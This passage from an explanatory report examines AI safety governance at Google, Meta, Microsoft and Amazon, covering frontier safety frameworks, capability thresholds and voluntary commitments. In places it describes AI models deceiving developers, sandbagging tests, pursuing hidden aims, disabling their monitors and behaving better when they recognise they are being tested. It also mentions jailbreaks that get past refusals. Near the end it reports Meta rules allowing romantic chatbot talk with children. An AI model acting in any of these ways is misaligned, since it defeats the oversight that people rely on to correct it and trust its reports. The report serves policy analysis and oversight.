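Three weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation in early September. Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. Its president, Kent Walker, is also Alphabet's chief legal officer.

The AI responsibility team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026). Erin Woo, a newspaper reporter, had seen the internal email that announced the move.

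Team members feared that they would lose some of their independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, so they might not know which questions to study. The move could also make it harder to identify cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that some team members asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but that Google refused.

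According to Blueprint for Free Speech, Google replied that many teams across the company work on AI safety, and that uniting its responsibility teams would give them more influence over the safety of its models and products. There is a reasonable case for the move, because the team no longer answers to the executive who must deliver Gemini, just as a company's auditors should not report to the head of the department they audit. If Kavukcuoglu dismissed a warning, Walker could take it directly to Pichai.

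But global affairs also lobbies governments, which may conflict with the responsibility team's work. Its lobbyists may be telling a government that Google's models don't need stricter laws in the same month that the responsibility team finds a serious biological risk. Walker would then be in charge of both the team that found the risk and the lobbyists whose argument it undermines. An independent auditor is also supposed to have a right to see a company's accounts, but Google has not published any guarantee that the responsibility team can examine unfinished models or talk freely with their developers.

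The staff's complaint about access is hard for Google to dismiss because Pichai made the same argument in 2024, when he moved responsible-AI teams into DeepMind to be closer to the models. Google may have learned something since then that made distance from the models more useful, but it has not explained what.

The transfer may not have changed who can stop a model's release. Google has not announced any change to the Launch Review forum, and the responsibility team may never have had a veto. Its influence probably came from test results that were awkward to ignore, and from working closely enough with developers to get those results before launch. No public account since August shows whether the team has kept that access. Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon both came out after the planned date of the move, but their release alone does not show whether the team had enough time with them or whether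 anyone listened to its advice.

### Meta and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg can decide nearly everything at Meta. The company founded its research lab, FAIR, in 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to lead it. LeCun later became chief AI scientist. FAIR published much of its work, gave away its software, and worked somewhat separately from the product teams. In 2025 Zuckerberg made FAIR part of Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. That October Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI groups, including some at FAIR, but none on the new team building its main models.

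LeCun announced the following month that he was leaving to start a company. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He disagreed with Meta about the direction of research, and his exit isn't evidence of a dispute over safety. He has been among the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human survival. Still, his reputation did not give him the power to preserve FAIR's old role once Zuckerberg wanted something else.

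Wang still led the lab in November 2026. If he wanted to hold back a model and Zuckerberg disagreed, Wang could argue or resign. He could not usefully appeal to the directors, because Zuckerberg chairs the board and has enough votes to decide who sits on it.

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. Mustafa Suleyman reported to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, when he took charge of Microsoft AI, and he still headed it in October 2026. Nadella also chairs the board, but the other directors could dismiss him, and he has no founder's shares to protect him. They would have little reason to do so while the company is doing well, so in practice his decisions are usually as final as Zuckerberg's.

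As a co-founder of DeepMind, Suleyman tried to put that lab beyond its parent's control. The lab he now runs at Microsoft has no such protection. But Microsoft can delay a release more easily than Google or Meta can, because it also sells OpenAI's models. If Suleyman asked for three more months to test a MAI model, Nadella could keep Copilot running on OpenAI's models in the meantime.

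## What does a frontier safety framework commit a company to?

A frontier safety framework sets out how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks and act on the results. Google's internal reviewers, for example, are supposed to follow its published rules when they consider a model that might be dangerous. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have a framework, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to write such frameworks, though a few already had one.

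In each framework, the company promises to take precautions before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The promise offers little protection if the company defines the ability too narrowly or accepts weak precautions, so the exact wording matters. The fullest example here is version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026.

### Google's capability thresholds

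Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it identifies how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. The threshold concerns what a model could do without safeguards, so a model that refuses every dangerous request can still reach it.

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, because a model may improve substantially between rounds of tests.

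| Risk area | Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tracked | Give people with low or medium resources enough help to create a material risk of significant harm | No level given |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Critical | Give the same people enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
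| Cyber attack | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | Change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, systematically enough to cause severe harm | Level 2+ |
| AI research and misalignment | Tracked | Understand its situation and get round basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | No level given |
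| AI research and misalignment | Critical (acceleration) | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Level 3 |
| AI research and misalignment | Critical (automation) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, for protecting model weights against increasingly capable thieves. Google added level 2+, which also protects against dishonest employees and well-funded criminals, for example through background checks and a security team on call around the clock. Google recommends higher levels for the two research thresholds because a thief could use a model that reaches them to build still more capable ones.

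Some of these definitions give Google a lot of leeway. A model reaches the acceleration threshold only once Google has used it and AI progress has sped up, so Google could add the stronger security after the model is already worth stealing. The alert threshold is meant to prevent this, if Google sets it early enough. The automation threshold depends partly on cost, so a model that could replace a whole research team at three times the team's cost would not meet it, although the price might fall within months.

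### A model that reaches the cyber threshold

Google's process has five steps. Suppose the company has trained a model, Model X, that is much better at breaking into computers than any of its earlier models.

The process starts with risk identification. Google's specialists use their own expertise and outside research to decide which dangers could be severe, then write scenarios for how each could happen. They have already done this for cyber attacks, so Model X adds little work at this stage unless it shows a new kind of ability.

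The next step is the inherent risk assessment, which estimates how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Google must normally do this before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For example, its staff might test Model X on 20 simulated break-ins and set the alert threshold at eight successes. These numbers are invented, because Google's framework contains none. The testers should give the model the kind of tools and computing power a real attacker would use, because it could look harmless without them.

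Say Model X succeeds 15 times. Google's staff then study how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level, bringing in outside experts "as needed", and conclude that the model has reached it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google has to prepare a response plan. If it thinks the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the threshold. Moving it is sensible when a test has become too easy to tell models apart, but a company that can change its own alert threshold should explain each time why the old one was wrong.

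The third step is mitigation. For Model X, Google recommends Level 2+ security for the weights. The model also needs deployment measures, which limit what users can do with it. These may include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations, checking users' identities and closing accounts. Google has no fixed list of required measures, and it may wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose them.

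Google then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Its staff try to bypass the safeguards and estimate how often attackers would succeed and how much damage they could do. Because Model X has reached a Critical Capability Level, they must also write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is now acceptable.

Google DeepMind researchers wrote a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about a different danger, that a model might secretly pursue its own aims. They argued that a model would need to be very good at both stealth and understanding its situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini had failed tests of these abilities. Model X has already shown that it can do the dangerous work, so its safety case would instead have to show that the safeguards hold, which is harder. One new jailbreak, a way of wording requests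 that gets past a model's refusals, could undo part of the argument.

The last step is to decide whether to accept the risk. Google may release Model X only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. Google sets no numerical limit for this and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It wants measures to be proportionate to the danger, "balancing safety with innovation". After the release, it monitors for incidents and sends any material change to the safety case back for review.

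### What Google may do without full safeguards

For all the misuse thresholds, Google requires the deployment measures only when it releases a model to outsiders, so it would not have to put them in place if it kept Model X for its own staff. It considers background checks and limits on access enough to stop its employees from misusing a model. That may well be true of most employees, but a single dishonest one could cause severe harm with a model capable of it.

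The rule is stricter for AI research and misalignment, where Google must also accept the residual risk before certain internal uses, such as having a model build the company's security systems or automate AI research. This makes sense because a misaligned model could do damage without a malicious user. However, Google does not need the deployment measures in place to keep training a model that has crossed any of its thresholds, provided it considers the security of the weights adequate.

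Google may also skip the capability assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers judge the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold. If that threshold is a critical one, the release still needs a safety case.

Releasing a model to a small group can have benefits. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that in October 2026 Google offered the model first to selected cyber defenders. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Defenders looking for such flaws need a model that will discuss attacks, and a few organisations are much easier to vet than millions of users. Google did assess Argon's cyber abilities, as its safety report shows.

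The most debatable condition lets Google consider, when it weighs the residual risk of a misuse threshold, whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. If 95 of every 100 would-be attackers could already get the same help from a rival's model, Google's model could enable at most five more, so strict safeguards on it would inconvenience Google's customers and stop very few attacks.

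That reasoning is sound for one company at one moment, but it works badly when several companies use it. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can point to the other's model and say that its own release added almost no danger, although the two releases together created all of it. The reasoning also assumes that the weaker model will stay available, but its owner might fix or withdraw it.

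Google treats the comparison as one factor among several, not as an automatic exemption. It also says that its measures will protect society only if all relevant developers take similar ones. Not all of them have done so yet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with such policies, and Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu are not among them. Alibaba releases the weights of many of its Qwen models, so anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Google could therefore often find a less protected rival model, though perhaps not one as capable as its own best model.

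The security rules have similar exceptions. Google may use a lower security level than recommended if its protection matches that of similar models elsewhere, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

### Who can stop Model X?

Google's framework does not name anyone. Its three-sentence section on governance says that Google has a "comprehensive internal governance structure", that responsibilities are clearly divided, and that there are legal, compliance and safety reviews with a way to escalate problems. The "appropriate governance function" that must approve Model X could be Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum or some other body.

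*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is a personal assessment by a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research institute, who complained that names were missing from the framework. The researcher liked much of the new version, above all the Tracked Capability Levels, because they make Google act before a risk becomes severe. The researcher also considered the higher security standard an improvement, since AI companies increasingly worry about their own insiders, and found the five steps easier to follow than earlier versions. The researcher tentatively welcomed Google's decision not to write a separate document for regulators, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI.

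The criticisms mostly concern vagueness:

- Google does not explain how significant harm from a chemical or biological weapon differs from severe harm, although that is the only difference between the two thresholds.
- It is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached the threshold for stealth and situational awareness. The researcher thought this was arguably the most important of the new thresholds to get right.
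- Google may consult outsiders, but it does not say when it will do so or what information they would get. Anthropic has at least promised to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

The most serious gap in Google's framework is probably that it doesn't name who decides, because almost every condition in it depends on somebody's judgement. What counts as "acceptable" depends on whether the decision belongs to a safety specialist who can refuse a release or to an executive who has promised the model by a certain date. Google could fix this in a paragraph without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

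Outsiders would not necessarily learn of a dangerous result. Google says it aims to inform governments when a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If Google believes its safeguards work, this aim does not apply, and governments would have to rely on its ordinary safety reports or their own legal powers to find out.

### How Google's framework changed

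The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in May 2024 and covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Google said then that if a model triggered an alert before the protections were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take extra precautions.

Version 2.0, published in February 2025, recommended a security level for each Critical Capability Level (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and proposed automated monitoring for models that might be capable of this. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind (2025) presented as one of the main changes.

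By November 2025, when Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), it had expanded the biosecurity area to include chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. It no longer treated autonomy as a separate area, and it had only an "exploratory" approach to misalignment. Version 3.1 then combined misalignment with AI research. It was the first version Google published without an announcement and the first in Google's own name, as earlier versions had referred to Google DeepMind.

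Over two years, the framework has expanded to cover more dangers and to require earlier responses to some of them, but its promise about pausing development has become less direct. Version 3.1 makes adequate security a condition for further development. This implies that Google would have to stop if it could not protect the model weights, but Google does not say anywhere that it would pause development.

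### What Google reported about Gemini 4

Gemini 4 Argon was the first of four models that Google released in seven weeks in autumn 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, twelve days after the launch for cyber defenders, describes the company's approach to the model's safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details and compares Argon with the thresholds in all four risk areas.

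Google's clearest finding was that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was taking over some parts of the research, with people still involved. On that evidence, Argon was below both critical research thresholds, because overall progress had not sped up substantially and no model could do all of a team's work.

A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu credited AI systems that help build their successors when he discussed Google's progress. Both statements can be true, because a model may write code in an hour that used to take a week while the project as a whole is still held up by limited computing power, experiments and human decisions. But the threshold depends on the word "substantially", and Google judges whether it has been met partly from private information about its own pace. An outsider who sees four models in seven weeks can't tell whether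 research has sped up or Google has finished several projects at once.

Google arranged independent outside testing of Argon for weapons, cyber attack and manipulation risks. It also examined whether the model recognised the weapons tests or did badly in them on purpose. This check matters because a model that hid an ability would appear to be below a threshold it had reached. Google separately tested its safeguards for cyber and weapons requests, including their resistance to jailbreaks.

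Google does not have to repeat all this for every model it releases. It treats versions as one model if they draw mainly on the same initial training run. A later version needs a new capability assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and, in Google's view, the improvement could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

The newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, shows how hard it can be to judge how much a model has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it scored only one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of ability. On an index of coding agents, the gain was about three points. If both models came from the same training run, the general score would suggest that little had changed, but the coding score would be the better guide to cyber risk.

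### Meta: high risk before safeguards

The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, starts with catastrophes the company wants to prevent and works backwards to the abilities that could cause them. One scenario is a small group without much skill making a chemical or biological weapon. Another is a model that finds and exploits flaws in popular software that human experts would need a month or more to find. The framework also includes loss of control, for example a model that disables the systems monitoring it.

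Meta's framework covers a harm only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve in the same way without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to repair. The last condition rules out many slow harms. Manipulation is not one of Meta's three risk areas, though the company covers large-scale scams under cybersecurity. The omission is a little odd for the owner of Facebook and Instagram, but Meta says it handles gradual harms through other safety processes. Google has a threshold for manipulation, though it expects the harm to develop more slowly than a cyber attack.

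Meta assigns each frontier model one of three risk levels before safeguards are applied. It can release a "moderate or lower" model without special measures. Releasing a "high" model could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios, so Meta must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower and check that the measures work. A "critical" model may pose a danger while Meta is still developing it, and Meta may continue development only once it has reduced the risk.

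In the earlier version 1.1, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Version 2 labels that level "Develop with Mitigations". A model whose risk Meta could not reduce would still have to wait, so the duty remains in a softer form. But version 2 is stricter about when a model counts as dangerous. The test in version 1.1 was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while the test in version 2 is mostly whether it could substantially contribute to one, which is easier to meet.

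Meta also specifies that the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the risk level, and that the chief AI officer must approve a release. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also runs the lab that builds the models. Meta is preparing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework confidentially, with protection against retaliation. Under the plan, all such reports, including any about Wang, would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the director and Wang.

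Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released in July 2026, is a good test of these rules because it crossed a threshold. Unlike the first Muse Spark, it was open to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, could not rule out the same rating for cyber attacks, and rated loss of control "moderate or lower". Meta then added safeguards, concluded that all three risks were moderate or lower, and released the model.

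Meta's cyber rating was cautious. The company treated the model as possibly dangerous, although it could have used a low score on one test to argue for a lower rating. The model solved 92.9% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, up from 65.4% for its predecessor. But it scored only 0.8% on ExploitGym, a harder test on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 14.8%.

The safeguards also did well in Meta's tests. In one set of conversations about cyber misuse, 2.8% of attacks got through, compared with 31.6% to 42.5% for three rival models. But a determined attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 76% (1 − 0.972⁵⁰). The true figure could be lower because real attempts resemble one another, and Meta also looks for persistent misuse across a user's conversations. Meta keeps the full list of safeguards secret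 so that attackers cannot plan around them. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the combination is strong enough.

The results on loss of control are harder to interpret. Muse Spark 1.1 passed two of four stealth tests designed by Google DeepMind, while its predecessor passed one, and its score for situational awareness rose from 29.3 to 55.1. In a test of harmful behaviour by agents, its failure rate fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. Meta concluded that the model lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies that would make it dangerous. The improvement in behaviour may be partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested, since its predecessor often did so and the new model has greater situational awareness.

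As far as the report shows, Meta followed its framework. It found a high risk, reduced it and published the results. As with the first Muse Spark, Meta judged its own product, which the framework allows.

### Microsoft and Amazon

In February 2025, Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework. Both frameworks cover weapons, cyber attacks and AI systems that work with little human help, particularly on AI research.

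Microsoft made the clearest promise to pause. If it found a risk it could not reduce enough, it would pause development and deployment until it had better safeguards. Its executives could approve a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was low or medium and the model's benefits outweighed it. Amazon promised not to release a model that crossed a critical threshold unless suitable safeguards were in place. The testing team had to report any such crossing to the company's chief security officer and lawyers as well as to the head of model development, so someone outside the lab would at least know about it.

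| Company and version | Thresholds | Duty to pause | Outside review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 3.1 (April 2026) | Five critical and two tracked levels in four areas | No general release until Google accepts the risk; training may continue if security is adequate | Where Google considers it appropriate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | Moderate, high and critical risk in three areas | No release at high or critical risk without working safeguards; at critical, development must also wait | Outside experts where Meta considers it appropriate | Chief AI officer, with the director of alignment and risk |
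| Microsoft (February 2025) | Low, medium, high and critical risk in three areas | Pause development and deployment if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough | Outside experts where Microsoft considers it appropriate | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Amazon (February 2025) | One critical threshold in each of three areas | No release above a threshold without suitable safeguards | Outside specialists may help with testing | Senior leadership |

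None of the four frameworks lets an outsider block a release. A company pauses only after it has itself found that a risk is too high, so even Microsoft's firm wording has no effect until its executives reach that conclusion.

In September 2026 Microsoft added a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets rules for its models' behaviour. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above ability, independence and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules to complete it.

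Meta has promised a similar document, a "model spec" that will cover honesty, accepting shutdown and not seeking power over people. It has also promised to test its models against the spec and publish the results. Such documents can support a safety framework, because a model that accepts shutdown is safer to test and easier to withdraw. But a model trained on such rules can still break them under pressure, so someone has to test for that before release. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and it plans to revise the draft before using it to guide model development from 2027.

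## Have the companies kept their safety promises?

Each company's own frontier safety framework followed broader public promises to governments. The companies made these voluntary commitments between July 2023 and May 2024, when politicians had begun to worry about AI but had passed few laws on it. On the whole, the companies kept the promises that had a clear deadline or suited their business, but their record on the rest is much weaker.

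### What the companies promised governments

ChatGPT alarmed governments as well as Google. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter urging labs to pause training of their strongest models for six months, and in May the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. That July seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, agreed to eight safety commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

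The signatories promised to work with outsiders to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made sound and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The reports had to cover safety tests and serious limitations, but the companies set no deadline for publishing them.

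*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. A strict reading excuses any company that trails the leaders. Amazon, which admits that its models have trailed, could argue that it never owed a report on any of them. The September version closed this gap by covering models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

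Britain took a different approach in September 2023, when its technology secretary asked companies to describe how they handled seven areas of safety ahead of the November AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) described an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior managers that recommended whether to go ahead with a model. It also outlined risk categories with matching safeguards, much like the framework that Google published seven months later.

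Most of this described current practice or work that Google was "exploring", so it contained few promises that Google could break. For example, Google said it was working to "evolve our disclosure practices", which almost any change would satisfy. At the summit itself, companies and governments agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, again including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They promised to assess risks before releasing a model, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks.

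| Promise | Pressure that preceded it | What an outsider can check | What the text left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | ChatGPT, calls for a pause, a meeting with company heads | Whether the company reports on each major model, rewards people who find flaws and marks AI-made images | How much testing is enough, and when a report is due |
| UK summit, autumn 2023 | A minister's request before the summit | Whether the company described its policies | Whether it follows them |
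| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments wanted firmer promises after Bletchley Park | Whether the company published a framework with thresholds, and whether it explains the role of outside testers | How high a company may set its thresholds |

The Seoul signatories also had to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google already had one, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. This is the clearest case of the four companies keeping a promise. They had promised a specific document by a specific date, so any journalist could have seen if a company had missed the deadline. Each company could also decide how strict its framework would be.

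### How the White House commitments fared

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. They answered the questions using documents that the 16 signatories had made public by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

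Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic had 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. Apple came last with 4. The two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, so a one-point gap, such as the one between Google and Microsoft, means very little.

The companies did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also served as advertising. Marking AI-made content had the highest average score, 92%, but half of the companies did not make sound or images and got those points almost automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%.

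The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but the lower figure matches their scores for individual companies. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. Meta had less to protect because it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time. But the commitment also covered unreleased weights, and a thief could have stolen those before Meta had finished testing the model.

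Companies also scored poorly on some of the most important questions for severe risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every danger on the White House list, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. None of the four companies with in-house labs earned either point. Google was one of only two companies to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, because it had made their assessments part of its pre-launch checks.

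A score of zero in this study can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a detailed account of how Google guards its model weights might help someone steal them. But for each security question, at least one company published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

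A point can be just as misleading. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company's other conduct counted against it. They had little choice, since the White House had never defined what protecting children meant, but this approach produces higher scores than a full review of conduct would.

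The scores also don't measure how much the promises changed the companies' behavior. Google was paying people to report security flaws long before 2023, and it would probably have continued without making a promise at the White House.

### Grades for safety and for openness

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to assess a company's whole approach to safety, not just its promises to governments. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Institute staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which Google DeepMind and Meta answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

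Google DeepMind got a C overall, the same as in the previous edition, and Meta rose from D to D+. No company did better than Anthropic's C+. Google DeepMind's best grade was a B− for sharing information, and its worst was a D for existential safety, meaning its plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Meta failed in that area, as did every company outside the top three. The index did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

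The experts' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came near a danger threshold. The changes to Google's and Meta's frameworks support this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is too strong for Google and Meta, whose frameworks still forbid a general release until the company has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

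The grades warrant some caution. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so a reader cannot see whether a C reflects agreement or a split between a B and a D. The Future of Life Institute is also a campaigner. It published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and it intends the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. A company could lose credit without making its models more dangerous, because one indicator asks whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025, and another rewards it for answering the index's questionnaire.

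Still, some of the experts' advice is specific and easy to check. They asked Google to specify who can stop a release (its framework leaves this unclear), appoint an executive risk officer, and arrange an independent audit.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much companies reveal. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a model is made, the model itself and how it is used. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Google lost 6 points and Amazon 2, while Meta lost 29, about half of its earlier score.

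Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine stayed the same. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying that its model could generate text, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to share. Only 30% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project. Microsoft and Baidu were among those that declined.

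| Company | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | −14 |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | −5 |
| Google | 77% | C | −6 |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not graded | Declined to take part |
| Amazon | 67% | Not graded | −2 |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | −29 |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | D− | First scored in 2025 (26 points) |

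A company's transparency is weak evidence that its models are safe. IBM scored 95 on transparency, far above every other company, and does not build frontier models. It earned points for disclosing information such as its data sources, which matters to authors and customers but reveals little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A company could also publish every test result and still release a dangerous model.

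All three measures depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The two best-documented disputes over particular promises were about things the companies had not published.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. The company published no model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The omission was awkward because Google researchers had helped develop model cards, as Google DeepMind had told the British government in 2023.

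In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged that the White House commitments almost certainly covered Google's new model. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it too.

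Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. On 28 April it added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them, according to *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI.

At the end of August, 60 British members of parliament and peers signed an open letter organised by PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Fortune, 2025) and complained that the first model card had almost nothing on outside testing. They also asked Google to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models.

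Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it had given the institute the model only after its release.

Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise one reads:

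- **Publishing a report (White House).** Google did publish one, and the commitment had no deadline. Three weeks without it still defeated much of the purpose, since people were already using the model.
- **Assessing risks before release (Seoul).** Google said it had tested the model internally first, and nobody has shown otherwise. The signatories had promised only to consider outside tests, so giving the model to the British institute afterwards did not clearly break this promise.
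- **Explaining the role of outsiders (Seoul).** This is the strongest charge. Reporters asked Google directly in April whether governments had tested the model, and Google gave a clear answer only in August.

Google has a partial defence on the last point. In October 2023, it and other companies had also accepted a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. In a report under that code, published on 22 April 2025, Google (2025) explained how outside groups, including an unnamed government body, had designed their own tests for Gemini 1.5. Some groups worked on the tests full time and others for a day or two a week. Google had therefore explained its use of outside testers in general terms, but for an older model than the one people were asking about.

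Other companies' safety reports were also late or brief. Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI published the report on its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short on detail. That makes Google's delay look more like part of a habit spreading among companies in a hurry than a decision about one model.

Google's later record is better. Its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same month as the model. The Gemini 4 Argon report, which covers outside testing, came twelve days after the model first launched, but that launch was limited to selected cyber defenders, whereas anyone could try Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start. The lawmakers' letter may have contributed to this improvement. But American and European laws on such reports were also coming into force, and Google's lawyers would have pressed for fuller documents without the letter.

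### Meta's chatbot rules for minors

The dispute at Meta was about everyday harm, which frontier safety frameworks mostly leave out. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on which chatbot answers staff should treat as acceptable. The rules let a chatbot hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them.

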